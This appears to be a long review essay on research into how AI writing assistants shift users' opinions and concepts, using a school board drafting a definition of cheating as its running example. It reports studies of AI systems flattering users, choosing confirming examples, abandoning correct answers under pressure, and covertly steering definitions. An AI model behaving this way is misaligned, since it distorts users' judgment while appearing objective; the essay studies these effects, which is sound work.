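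The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. A similar effect in a drafting session would be a problem for the school board, because a definition of cheating depends on which students the people writing it think about.

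People took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, probably because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

### Warnings and awareness

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

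Other studies had similar results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels explaining that an AI system flatters its users changed what people thought of the system but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. Eder et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that people could recognize when an AI system was tailoring its answers to their personal context, and admit that this influenced them, without resisting the influence. People who rated their own expertise as low were more susceptible, which is worrying for anyone who uses an assistant because the subject is new to them.

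People can also underestimate an AI system's effect on them even when they distrust it. *First Impressions* (2026) compared AI summaries with information from other users. The summaries had more influence about twice as often as participants ranked them as the more influential source, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

Warnings may work better against misinformation because it contains false claims that people can find. Everything an assistant suggests about the death penalty could be true, and a warning that the assistant is biased doesn't supply the arguments it left out. Likewise, warning the chair that her assistant tends to define cheating too broadly wouldn't show her which honest students its draft would punish. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

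### Do ordinary assistants do this too?

The most obvious objection to the Cornell experiments is that the researchers built their assistants to be one-sided. This took some effort in 2023, because GPT-3's suggestions began to follow people's own views when they argued strongly for the other side. Jakesch and colleagues therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence each person had written. Without it, the suggestions would have favored the intended side less consistently.

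Bhat and colleagues reply that an ordinary assistant also has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. They think a strongly one-sided assistant makes the effect of these choices easier to see. They accept that their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated systems, and that the effects may be weaker with neutral ones.

The reply is right that an assistant can't avoid choosing, but that doesn't mean its choices all lean in one direction or lean far enough to matter. An ordinary assistant that raised strict considerations one day and lenient ones the next would make the board's definition less predictable without favoring either side.

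There is some evidence that ordinary models lean consistently. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts based on human writing, with instructions to preserve its voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) and measured how far the model had moved it. Their main analysis counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since a person would be unlikely to publish one that didn't.

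Most of the models still moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, pushed posts toward the "in favor" side on every topic except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar leanings, so trying a second assistant may not expose the problem. Asking an assistant for its opinion isn't a reliable check either, because the models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly but tended to make other people's posts more hostile to it. The study didn't compare the models with human editors, who might well have leanings of their own.

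Small changes like these can add up when people influence one another. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion it treats as neutral and *m* is the weight it leaves on the original. Each person then combines their starting opinion, given weight *λ*, with the edited opinions of others. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, *ν* is 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.2. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.53, but after enough rounds everyone settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. This result comes from equations, not from observing people, but it suggests why a board whose members all polish their emails with the same assistant might have more to worry about than a single writer.

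A larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people correct an ordinary assistant when they have the chance. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

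Readers who didn't know which version was which saw the AI-assisted writers as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Most writers had said they wouldn't want an assistant to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up, the researchers told some people that AI tends to do this, but those people edited no more often than before. The study measured readers' impressions, not changes in the writers' own opinions. But such impressions matter for a definition too, since teachers will apply a rule as they understand it, whatever the chair meant.

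In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an ordinary assistant however they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral 68.9 percent more often than essays by people without it. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the results. People who used the assistant only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had none. But they chose to use it this way, so the contrast with heavy users may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

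Ordinary assistants made opinions look stronger in Röttger's study and more neutral in Abdulhai's. The tasks may explain this, because Röttger's participants gave the assistant a side to argue, while Abdulhai's heavy users often let it write the essay. Either change could matter in a policy, since an overconfident definition hides borderline cases and an evasive one leaves teachers to settle them.

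Even a request to correct grammar can change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT's release. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edited sentence still concluded that America wasn't ready, but its reason now supported the opposite conclusion, and the "perhaps" was gone. A similar edit to a definition could reverse one of its conditions.

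### From opinions to definitions

None of these experiments had people write a definition, and we can't infer from a half-point shift on an opinion scale which cases someone would classify differently. The chair could come to dislike AI homework more without changing her definition, or she could adopt a definition that covers twice as many students while her opinion of AI stays the same.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closer to the work of drafting. People answered questions that required analysis and synthesis, and their answers resembled the AI's suggestions in wording and structure, especially when the AI had given a finished answer rather than an outline. Similarity in meaning also tended to rise, but not consistently. This suggests that asking for a complete definition is riskier than asking for a list of things to consider, though borrowed wording alone doesn't show that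 people adopted the assistant's concept. Experiments on suggested labels test this more directly because they measure how people sort cases.

People's existing concepts can also withstand an assistant's suggestions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Baumler and Daumé in which story writers kept to gender stereotypes even when a model suggested words that went against them. A chair with firm views about cheating may be similarly hard to sway. But *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that Indian participants moved toward Western writing patterns when they used AI suggestions in tasks meant to bring out their own cultural practices and values.

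Suggestions might steer people less when they draft definitions. Many of them use a chat window, where no suggestion appears two seconds after they stop typing, so they can think before they ask for help. Bhat and colleagues say it is not yet known whether reactive writing occurs with tools like these. A definition is also short enough to test against cases one by one, and the chair has to defend hers to colleagues who didn't write it with her.

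But the question "Do I agree with this?" is a worse test for a definition than for an opinion. An essay about social media can leave out a point and still be true, but a definition is supposed to get every case right. The chair can agree with a suggested definition after thinking only of the obvious cases. To find the others, she would have to stop reading the suggestion and ask herself what she thinks cheating is.

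## The case that agreement does the steering

A chair who writes her own definition of cheating before she opens the assistant won't start from its first draft. But if she then asks whether her definition holds up, the assistant will probably agree and offer examples that fit. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that such examples can make even a perfectly rational person more and more certain of a wrong idea, although every example is correct. Fact-checking can catch an assistant that makes things up, but it would find nothing false in these examples. Comparing the chair's definition before and after the conversation would also show no change, because she keeps the one she began with.

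### How true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. In their model, a user tries to discover a rule from examples:

1. She has seen a little evidence and gives each possible rule a probability.
2. She picks one rule, with the likelier rules having a better chance, and tells the assistant about it.
3. The assistant gives her an example. An unbiased assistant ignores what she said and draws a case from the true rule, while a sycophantic one draws a case from her rule.
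4. She assumes that the example came from the true rule and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the odds between two rules by how much more probable the example was under one than under the other.

Suppose there are only two possible rules. The narrow one allows 10 cases, and the broad one, which is true, allows those 10 and 90 more. The user thinks the rules equally likely and happens to pick the narrow one, so a sycophantic assistant shows her one of the 10 cases that rule allows. If she treats the example as a random draw from the true rule, it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so the odds now favor the narrow rule 10 to 1. A second example makes them 100 to 1, and she is 99 percent sure of a false rule. If the assistant had drawn from the broad rule instead, its first example would have had a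 90 percent chance of falling outside the narrow rule and refuting it.

Her only mistake was about where the examples came from. If she had known that the assistant was drawing them from her own rule, she would have expected one of those 10 cases whichever rule was true, and the odds would have stayed even.

Other users would pick the broad rule, and a sycophantic assistant would show them cases from that. If users pick at even odds, one example leaves them like this:

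| Rule the user picked | Case the assistant showed | Share of users | Belief in the narrow rule afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One of the 10 | 50% | 10/11 |
| Broad | One of the other 90 | 45% | 0 |
| Broad | One of the 10 | 5% | 10/11 |

The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.55 × 10/11, or one half, the same as before anyone asked for an example. Nearly all the users feel they have learned something, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. With an unbiased assistant, 90 percent of them would have rejected the narrow rule, and the average belief in it would have fallen to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

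This holds for any number of rules. Let P(*h*) be the probability a user gives rule *h* before seeing a case, and P(*d* | *h*) the probability of case *d* if *h* is true. After seeing *d*, she updates P(*h*) to P(*d* | *h*)P(*h*)/P(*d*), where P(*d*) is the sum of P(*d* | *h*)P(*h*) over all rules. If users pick rules in proportion to their beliefs, and the assistant draws cases from the rules they pick, case *d* comes up with probability P(*d*). The average belief afterward is the sum, over all cases, of the updated belief times P(*d*). P(*d*) cancels, which leaves P(*h*) times the sum of P(*d* | *h*) over all cases. That sum is 1, so the average is still P(*h*).

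The user in this model has no wish to be right and doesn't look for support. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model in which a perfect reasoner goes wrong with a sycophantic chatbot. In that model, each approval leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also approves.

Suppose the school board's chair has written the narrow definition, which covers only students who pass off an AI tool's work as their own. When she asks for examples, the assistant describes a student who pastes in a whole essay, one who submits generated code, and one who copies an assistant's answers by hand to disguise their source. Nearly everyone would call all three cheating, so her definition seems to have passed three tests. But a wider definition would have passed them too, and none of the three is like the student who attaches a note disclosing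 the AI use and does no work.

The danger is smaller when a definition is too wide. Examples drawn evenly from the wide draft would soon include a student who had only her spelling corrected, and the chair could see that this wasn't cheating. The user in the model has to trust that each example belongs, but people refining a concept they already use can often tell whether it does. They can only judge the cases they are shown, though, and an assistant that keeps to typical examples will leave out the awkward ones on both sides of the boundary.

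### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most people tried sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". The rule was only that the numbers increased, so these sets fitted it too. Later psychologists pointed out that testing this way is often sensible, for instance when what you are looking for is rare. It goes wrong when the guess is a special case of the true rule, as it was here.

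In the new version, an assistant running on GPT-5.1 chose the numbers, and the rule was that all three had to be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They guessed and rated again after each of two more sequences from the assistant. Different groups had assistants with different instructions:

| Assistant | How it chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
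|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Confirming | To fit both the person's guess and the true rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Disconfirming | To break the person's guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group had an assistant that was instructed to praise their thinking and make them feel intelligent, but not how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, about six more people than in the default group. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that praise did extra harm.

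People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the default assistant. Their confidence also fell by an average of 56.8 points. Ratings can't go below 0, so they must have begun with an average confidence of at least 56.8, after seeing a single set of numbers. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the others presumably began about as sure. The default assistant could therefore do harm without adding much confidence, because people were already too sure and it left out the examples that would have made them doubt.

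Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they at least learned that they hadn't, which is useful to know before putting a definition into a policy.

Surprisingly, random sequences worked better than ones chosen to prove people wrong. This may be because a sequence chosen to break a guess can suggest another guess that is also too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still goes up in equal steps. A random set of even numbers has no other pattern to notice.

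### How much the experiment supports

Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than the fivefold difference suggests. Batista and Griffiths tested the theory most directly by comparing confirming and disconfirming assistants. They had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming one. Fewer did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.143). The difference between the default assistant and random sequences was highly significant, but that comparison was exploratory.

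The evidence that the default assistant behaves like the confirming one is also imprecise. The researchers counted the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default rate of 5.9 percent. The results on confidence are stronger, because the difference between +9.5 and −20.6 was large and the comparison was planned.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. If the dropouts were those who found the task hardest, the random sequences would look more helpful than they were. This probably doesn't explain the result, because even if a fifth of the group had left and all of them would have failed, about 24 percent would still have found the rule.

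The experiment's implications are less clear for concepts that have no right answer. Batista and Griffiths knew the rule, so they could tell who had found it and which examples came from it. Nobody knows the rule for "cheating" in this way, and the board is partly deciding what the rule will be. If several definitions would serve the board's purpose, a chair who becomes surer of hers hasn't necessarily moved away from the truth or failed to approach it.

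She can still become more confident than her evidence justifies. Examples that every plausible definition treats alike give her no reason to prefer one definition over another, however many she sees. She would have learned more from a case that her definition and its rivals classify differently. An assistant that leaves out such a case can steer her even when there is no hidden rule to find.

The task was also brief and abstract. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, and few people have strong feelings about sets of even numbers. The chair has years of experience with students, so she should depend less on the assistant's examples. Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

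### Certainty and trust

Two larger groups of experiments studied beliefs that people do care about, though neither asked anyone to define anything. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at how people judge their own behavior in a conflict. This is close to sorting cases, because people have to decide whether a particular act was wrong, but they have a personal stake in the case.

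The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

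In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants either read a reply about an imagined conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. The assistant sided with some participants and disapproved of others' actions. People it sided with felt more "in the right", by 25 percent in the live conversations and by 43 and 62 percent with the imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right. Among the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those from people with the agreeable assistant included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

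The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be how the replies made people less willing to make amends, though the analysis was exploratory. If so, people went wrong because of what the assistant left out, as they did in the number task.

A neutral, machine-like reply had the same effect on people's judgments as a warm one, so the chair probably couldn't protect herself by telling her assistant to skip the compliments. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human didn't help either, although it made them trust the reply less.

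The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the agreeable assistant making people more certain and how much from the critical one giving them doubts. Either way, the chair would have judged differently with a different assistant.

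*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), people in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

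The third experiment is the most useful here because it separated two things sycophantic chatbots do. Some chatbots gave participants facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed with what participants said. The one-sided facts were the main reason people became more certain and extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the account of Batista and Griffiths, who also blame the choice of evidence. Praise, the most obvious sign of sycophancy, may therefore be a poor guide to how much an assistant is steering someone.

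People are bad at noticing this one-sidedness. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described an assistant that had merely taken their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They also rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. If the chair tried two assistants and kept the one whose judgment seemed better, she might well keep the more sycophantic one.

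A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found weaker effects. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. People changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, and their confidence rose a little on average. Neither result differed significantly between the versions.

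The one hint of an effect was that people lost confidence in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent of those with the default. The overall test for this outcome narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it still gives reason to doubt that a short agreeable conversation always makes people noticeably surer. People also already know a lot about workweeks, whereas in the number task nearly all their evidence came from the assistant. A chair would depend on the assistant more for cases outside her experience, such as homework in subjects she has never taught.

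Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people like being agreed with. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the default. But although the objective version was told to stay respectful, its instructions also gave it a different manner from the others, so it's unclear whether participants disliked the disagreement or the manner. The two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough.

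### How sycophantic are current models?

In Naveed and Fain's study, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view between 72 and 80 percent of the time on questions with two options. An assistant that ignored the user's view would agree half the time. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default version ended up with the right answer on 59.6 percent of questions, compared with 81.9 percent for the objective version. The two were about equally accurate on neutral general-knowledge questions.

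In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. Another model played a user who cited personal experience, repeated requests and pushed back over five messages. A conversation counted as a failure if the assistant gave the user unwarranted support at any point, for example by accepting without evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. Five of the eight models failed in about half of the conversations or more.

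These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers drafted two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that had already made a current model fail. Their finding that the problem came after the assistant's first reply in 94 percent of the failures is likely to carry over better to ordinary use. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found in *SPINE* that four commercial models gave up correct positions more often as conversations grew longer. So an assistant that objects to the chair's definition at first may stop objecting once she has defended it a few times, even if she has given no new reasons.

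Instructions help a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritize accuracy, the failure rate fell to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the replies also became colder. In conversations designed to test this, Gemini's rate of failing to respond properly to users' feelings or choices rose from 5.5 percent to 41.8 percent. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of the coldness but left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did. A school board drafting a homework policy can put up with a cold assistant, though its members may trust it less.

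Measurements like these depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models in their ordinary chat apps and through the programming interface that developers use, and reports the difference stated in its title. A figure from the developer interface may therefore not apply to the app, which the chair would most likely use.

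A good score on these tests also wouldn't rule out the problem that Batista and Griffiths describe, because the tests mainly count cases where an assistant endorses something false or unsupported. The confirming assistant in the number task could have passed such a test, since it gave only sequences that followed the true rule. Naveed and Fain come closer by measuring how often an assistant accepts the assumptions behind a user's question without challenging them. The default version did this in about 50 percent of its replies and the objective version in about 20 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models choose one-sided examples for a definition.

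### Where the sycophancy comes from

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three models was present before developers trained them on people's ratings. The usual explanation is that this training causes sycophancy because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and the trust scores above make that plausible. The models' developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and the researchers tested every copy for abandoning correct answers, echoing opinions and excessive affirmation.

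On every test, models trained on sample answers already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training, which comes later. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even before they were trained as assistants, the models echoed the user's opinion 71 to 72 percent of the time.

Later training did increase the echoing of opinions, the test closest to the chair's situation. One model's rate rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent during preference training. Another's rose only slightly at that stage, but went from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. All three models are small, and the companies that make the leading assistants don't publish their training in this detail, so the share of sycophancy that comes from each stage may be different in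 those assistants. If it is similar, developers who only change how they use ratings will leave most of the sycophancy in place.

Batista and Griffiths offer several possible reasons why an assistant would choose confirming examples. One is the reward for agreement. Another is that a language model continues a text in a probable way, and examples that support a stated belief make a more coherent continuation. A third, which doesn't involve flattery, is that the assistant may read a stated guess as a request to verify it. When a chair types in her definition and asks for examples, the most natural reading is that she wants examples that fit it. She might get a more useful set by describing the homework policy without including her definition.

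## The case that some steering is unavoidable and should be open to challenge

Even if the chair keeps her definition to herself and only describes the homework policy, the assistant can't list everything a student might hand in, so it has to choose which cases to give her and in what order. It also has to put some draft first, and every wording has associations. For example, "unauthorized help" makes people think of permission, while "dishonest work" makes them think of lying. Some people conclude that no helper is neutral, and that we should ask which influences are legitimate. They rely mostly on philosophical argument rather than experiment, but their argument is about concepts themselves, not opinions.

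Doing without an assistant wouldn't solve the problem, because the chair's colleagues have favorite cases too. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* makes the more general point that people create concepts, argue over them and police their use, and that nobody can step outside that activity to design one.

Keeping an old concept isn't neutral either. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, describe how mechanical ventilation unsettled the concept of death. By the 1960s, machines could keep some patients breathing indefinitely with no significant brain activity. Doctors and families didn't know whether these patients were alive, whether surgeons could use their organs, or whether switching off the machine would be killing. The old concept didn't settle these questions, and the uncertainty ended only when a new one, brain death, came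 into use. Similarly, if a school keeps a definition of cheating from before chatbots that covers only "help from another person", it permits essays written by AI, whether or not anyone meant it to.

An influence counts as steering only if the person doesn't notice it or wouldn't accept it if they did. So even if every assistant leans, the chair could learn about some of her assistant's leanings and accept or correct them. She couldn't find them all, because nobody can check every case an assistant left out. People who hold this view therefore strongly emphasize being able to object later.

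### Changing concepts for people's own good

Conceptual ethics is the study of which concepts we ought to use. According to its PhilPeople summary, *Conceptual ethics and the ethics of implementation* (2025) argues for separating this study from the question of how we may get other people to use those concepts. The board might find an excellent definition and still be wrong to introduce it without the teachers noticing.

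Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people inquire or form beliefs, without consulting them, to improve their thinking. Courts practice it when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury, because people tend to give such evidence too much weight. In *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, Kitsik (2022) asks whether it is acceptable to practice it by changing people's concepts.

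This definition also covers harmless acts, such as rounding off the time when a stranger asks. Kitsik therefore focuses on cases where someone deliberately shapes other people's beliefs by relying on assumptions about how those people think. She thinks the people influenced could reasonably object if the influence is significant and an open explanation or argument was possible instead. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation might say that the chance of survival is 99 percent, knowing that this sounds better than a 1 percent chance of death. The statement is true, and the patient may be right to hear it as a recommendation. But the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and given reasons, which would have left the patient more control.

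Concepts can influence people in the same way. One of Kitsik's examples is "Boche", a slur that leads people who use it to infer that Germans are cruel. Removing the word from use might weaken the inference, but one could also tell people why the stereotype is false. Kitsik doesn't object to philosophers who publish a new definition and leave readers free to reject it, as Haslanger did. She worries about strategies such as talking as if a word already had its new meaning, or winning over a few influential speakers so that everyone else follows, mostly without ever hearing the argument.

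One reply is that something will shape people's concepts anyway, and a well-meaning engineer is better than chance or a malicious one. Defenders of nudging make the same argument about cafeterias, where people tend to choose the food at eye level and some food has to go there. Kitsik answers that engineers can explain how concepts affect thinking, propose a change and give their reasons, so they don't have to choose between acting without consultation and doing nothing. This seems right. Even if no helper is neutral and the chair can't avoid being influenced, that isn't a reason to hide the influence from her.

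Many people would also rather not hear a case for every word they use. Kitsik accepts this is reasonable, but says an engineer can't assume everyone feels that way. She compares it to hugging an acquaintance without asking. Even if most people are happy to be hugged, some aren't, and it seems worse to hug someone who objects than to disappoint someone who would have liked it.

Kitsik takes appeals to other people's interests more seriously. When soccer fans say that one team is "raping" another, they may make it easier to think of rape victims as people who should have fought harder, and harder to see rape as a serious injustice. She thinks campaigners against the metaphor are probably justified in using social pressure as well as argument, because the ideas it encourages are clearly false and cause suffering. She is more doubtful about a campaign that used social pressure and official language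 guidelines to spread Haslanger's definition of woman, because reasonable people disagree about which aspects of gender deserve the most attention. Stronger reasons can therefore outweigh her objection.

Her argument concerns deliberate influence, so it is hard to apply to some of what assistants do. If an assistant habitually defines cheating in terms of copying, perhaps nobody planned that, but the chair loses just as much control as if someone had. The argument applies more directly when developers train an assistant to avoid certain associations.

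### When developers correct a bias

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, propose that removing bias from language models could improve people's concepts. They assume that a concept has both a definition and a prototype, which is the set of features people associate with its typical members. The definition of a nurse doesn't exclude men, but the prototype is heavily female, so someone who knows that men can be nurses may still mistake a male nurse for a doctor. Language models learn such associations from human writing. If developers correct these associations in a model's answers, people who read the answers may gradually change their own prototypes.

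Developers can make the correction with human feedback. They write rules, such as one against stereotypes, and have people rank the model's replies by how well they follow the rules. They then train a second model to imitate the rankings, and train the first model to produce replies that the second one scores highly.

It isn't always clear what they should correct. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias:

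- The association is false. About 85 percent of nurses in the United States were women in 2017, so a model that used female pronouns for nurses 95 percent of the time would be inaccurate.
- The association is accurate but depends on social conditions that could change. The 85 percent figure may itself be an example.
- The association is accurate and would survive such changes, but relying on it can be unfair. Women are shorter than men on average, but a coach who rejects Jan for the basketball team on that basis hasn't looked at how well she plays.

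Correcting a false association makes the model more accurate, but changing an accurate one may make it less accurate. Simion argues that we should improve a concept only if we don't lose knowledge by doing so. Making a model describe half of all nurses as men might break that rule. Podosky, in *Ideology and normativity*, replies that some worthwhile projects aim to lose knowledge, because thought and reality depend on each other. If people stopped picturing nurses as women, for instance, more men might become nurses. Rudolph and colleagues point out that a rule against harmful generalizations doesn't distinguish true ones from false ones, though they don't say that developers should remove every accurate association.

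A correction like this could affect the school board's definition without changing its wording. Suppose a model associated cheating with students who write in a second language, and its developer trained the association away. The chair would be less likely to think of those students as typical cheats, and might test her definition on different cases. This could well be an improvement, but it's fair to ask who authorized it. The developer chose the rules and the people it hired applied them, while the chair, her colleagues and the students had no say.

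Rudolph and colleagues share this concern. Few institutions can afford to train the best models, so those few could end up making choices that affect everyone's concepts. But leaving a model alone is also a choice, since it would keep the biases in its training data and might exaggerate them. In one set of images Rudolph and colleagues mention, cooking was over 33 percent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on the images increased the disparity to 68 percent. A developer might even claim a duty to intervene. Simion and Kelp's *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering* (2026) considers such duties and when changing concepts is permissible.

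None of this shows that the developer should decide alone. By Kitsik's reasoning, the developer has a fairly good case for acting without consultation when an association is false and harmful, but a weaker one when reasonable people disagree about what would be better. Developers also have reason to doubt their own judgment. According to McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, we shouldn't expect it to be easier to find out which concepts we ought to use than to answer more traditional philosophical questions, and it may be harder.

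The benefit is also uncertain. Rudolph and colleagues expect corrected models to affect people much as better media portrayals do, but they report no experiment in which a corrected model changed anyone's prototypes.

### Does anyone control what words mean?

Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, doubts that anyone has much control over how meanings change. He argues that what a word refers to depends partly on history, which nobody can alter, and on billions of uses over long periods. Even if we knew all these facts, we wouldn't know how they combine to determine a meaning. If he is right, neither a philosopher nor an AI company can decide what "cheating" will mean in English.

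This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can influence a change without controlling it. An assistant that offers similar definitions to many users might shift how they use a word, even though nobody chose the outcome. Rudolph and colleagues add that doubts like Cappelen's apply to whatever fixes a word's extension, and that prototypes may be easier to change. The school board only needs a definition for its own policy, not a change in English, and it can adopt that definition by a vote, as the astronomers did with "planet".

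Queloz and Bieber (2022), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a society can make it easier or harder for people to deliberately change concepts. In some fields, people need a shared technical vocabulary, and an institution should have the power to enforce it. But there are also liberal and democratic reasons to make new concepts hard to implement by default. Both considerations apply to a homework policy, because teachers need a common rule, but "cheating" is also an ordinary moral word in which parents and students have a stake. An assistant that can produce a polished definition in seconds removes one of the obstacles that used to slow changes to concepts.

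### Told, willing or able to object

These arguments suggest three tests of whether an influence on a concept is legitimate:

- Disclosure: someone has told the person about the influence.
- Endorsement: the person would accept the influence after learning about it and thinking it over.
- Contestability: the person can challenge the result and has a real chance of changing it.

The tests can disagree about the same board, depending on how it arrived at its definition.

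| How the board got its definition | Disclosure | Endorsement | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice says that the assistant favors strict rules. The chair, who wanted a lenient one, uses its draft anyway, and the board fixes the policy for the year. | Passes | Fails, since she would reject the influence if she thought about it | Fails |
| Developers trained the assistant to mention students who write in a second language, but didn't say so. It mentions one, and the chair exempts translation. | Fails | Passes, since she would be glad of the training | Doubtful, since nobody knows there was a choice to question |
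| The chair doesn't know that the assistant favors strict rules. The board publishes its draft beside a more lenient one, lists the students each would punish, and votes after hearing objections. | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |

Disclosure is the easiest test to pass, but it may achieve little, since warnings didn't reduce the shift in opinions in the Cornell experiments. Kitsik's higher standard for consultation requires that people hear what a proposed change is for and how it works, and be free to refuse it.

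Endorsement is closer to what people care about. Queloz argues in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, according to PhilPeople's description of the book, that we should choose concepts according to our needs, including the concerns we endorse on reflection. But endorsement is hard to check in advance. A developer may guess correctly that the chair would welcome a reminder about students who write in Spanish, but be wrong about something else. Asking her afterward doesn't fully solve this, because if the assistant has led her to think of cheating as copying, she may approve of its influence for that reason.

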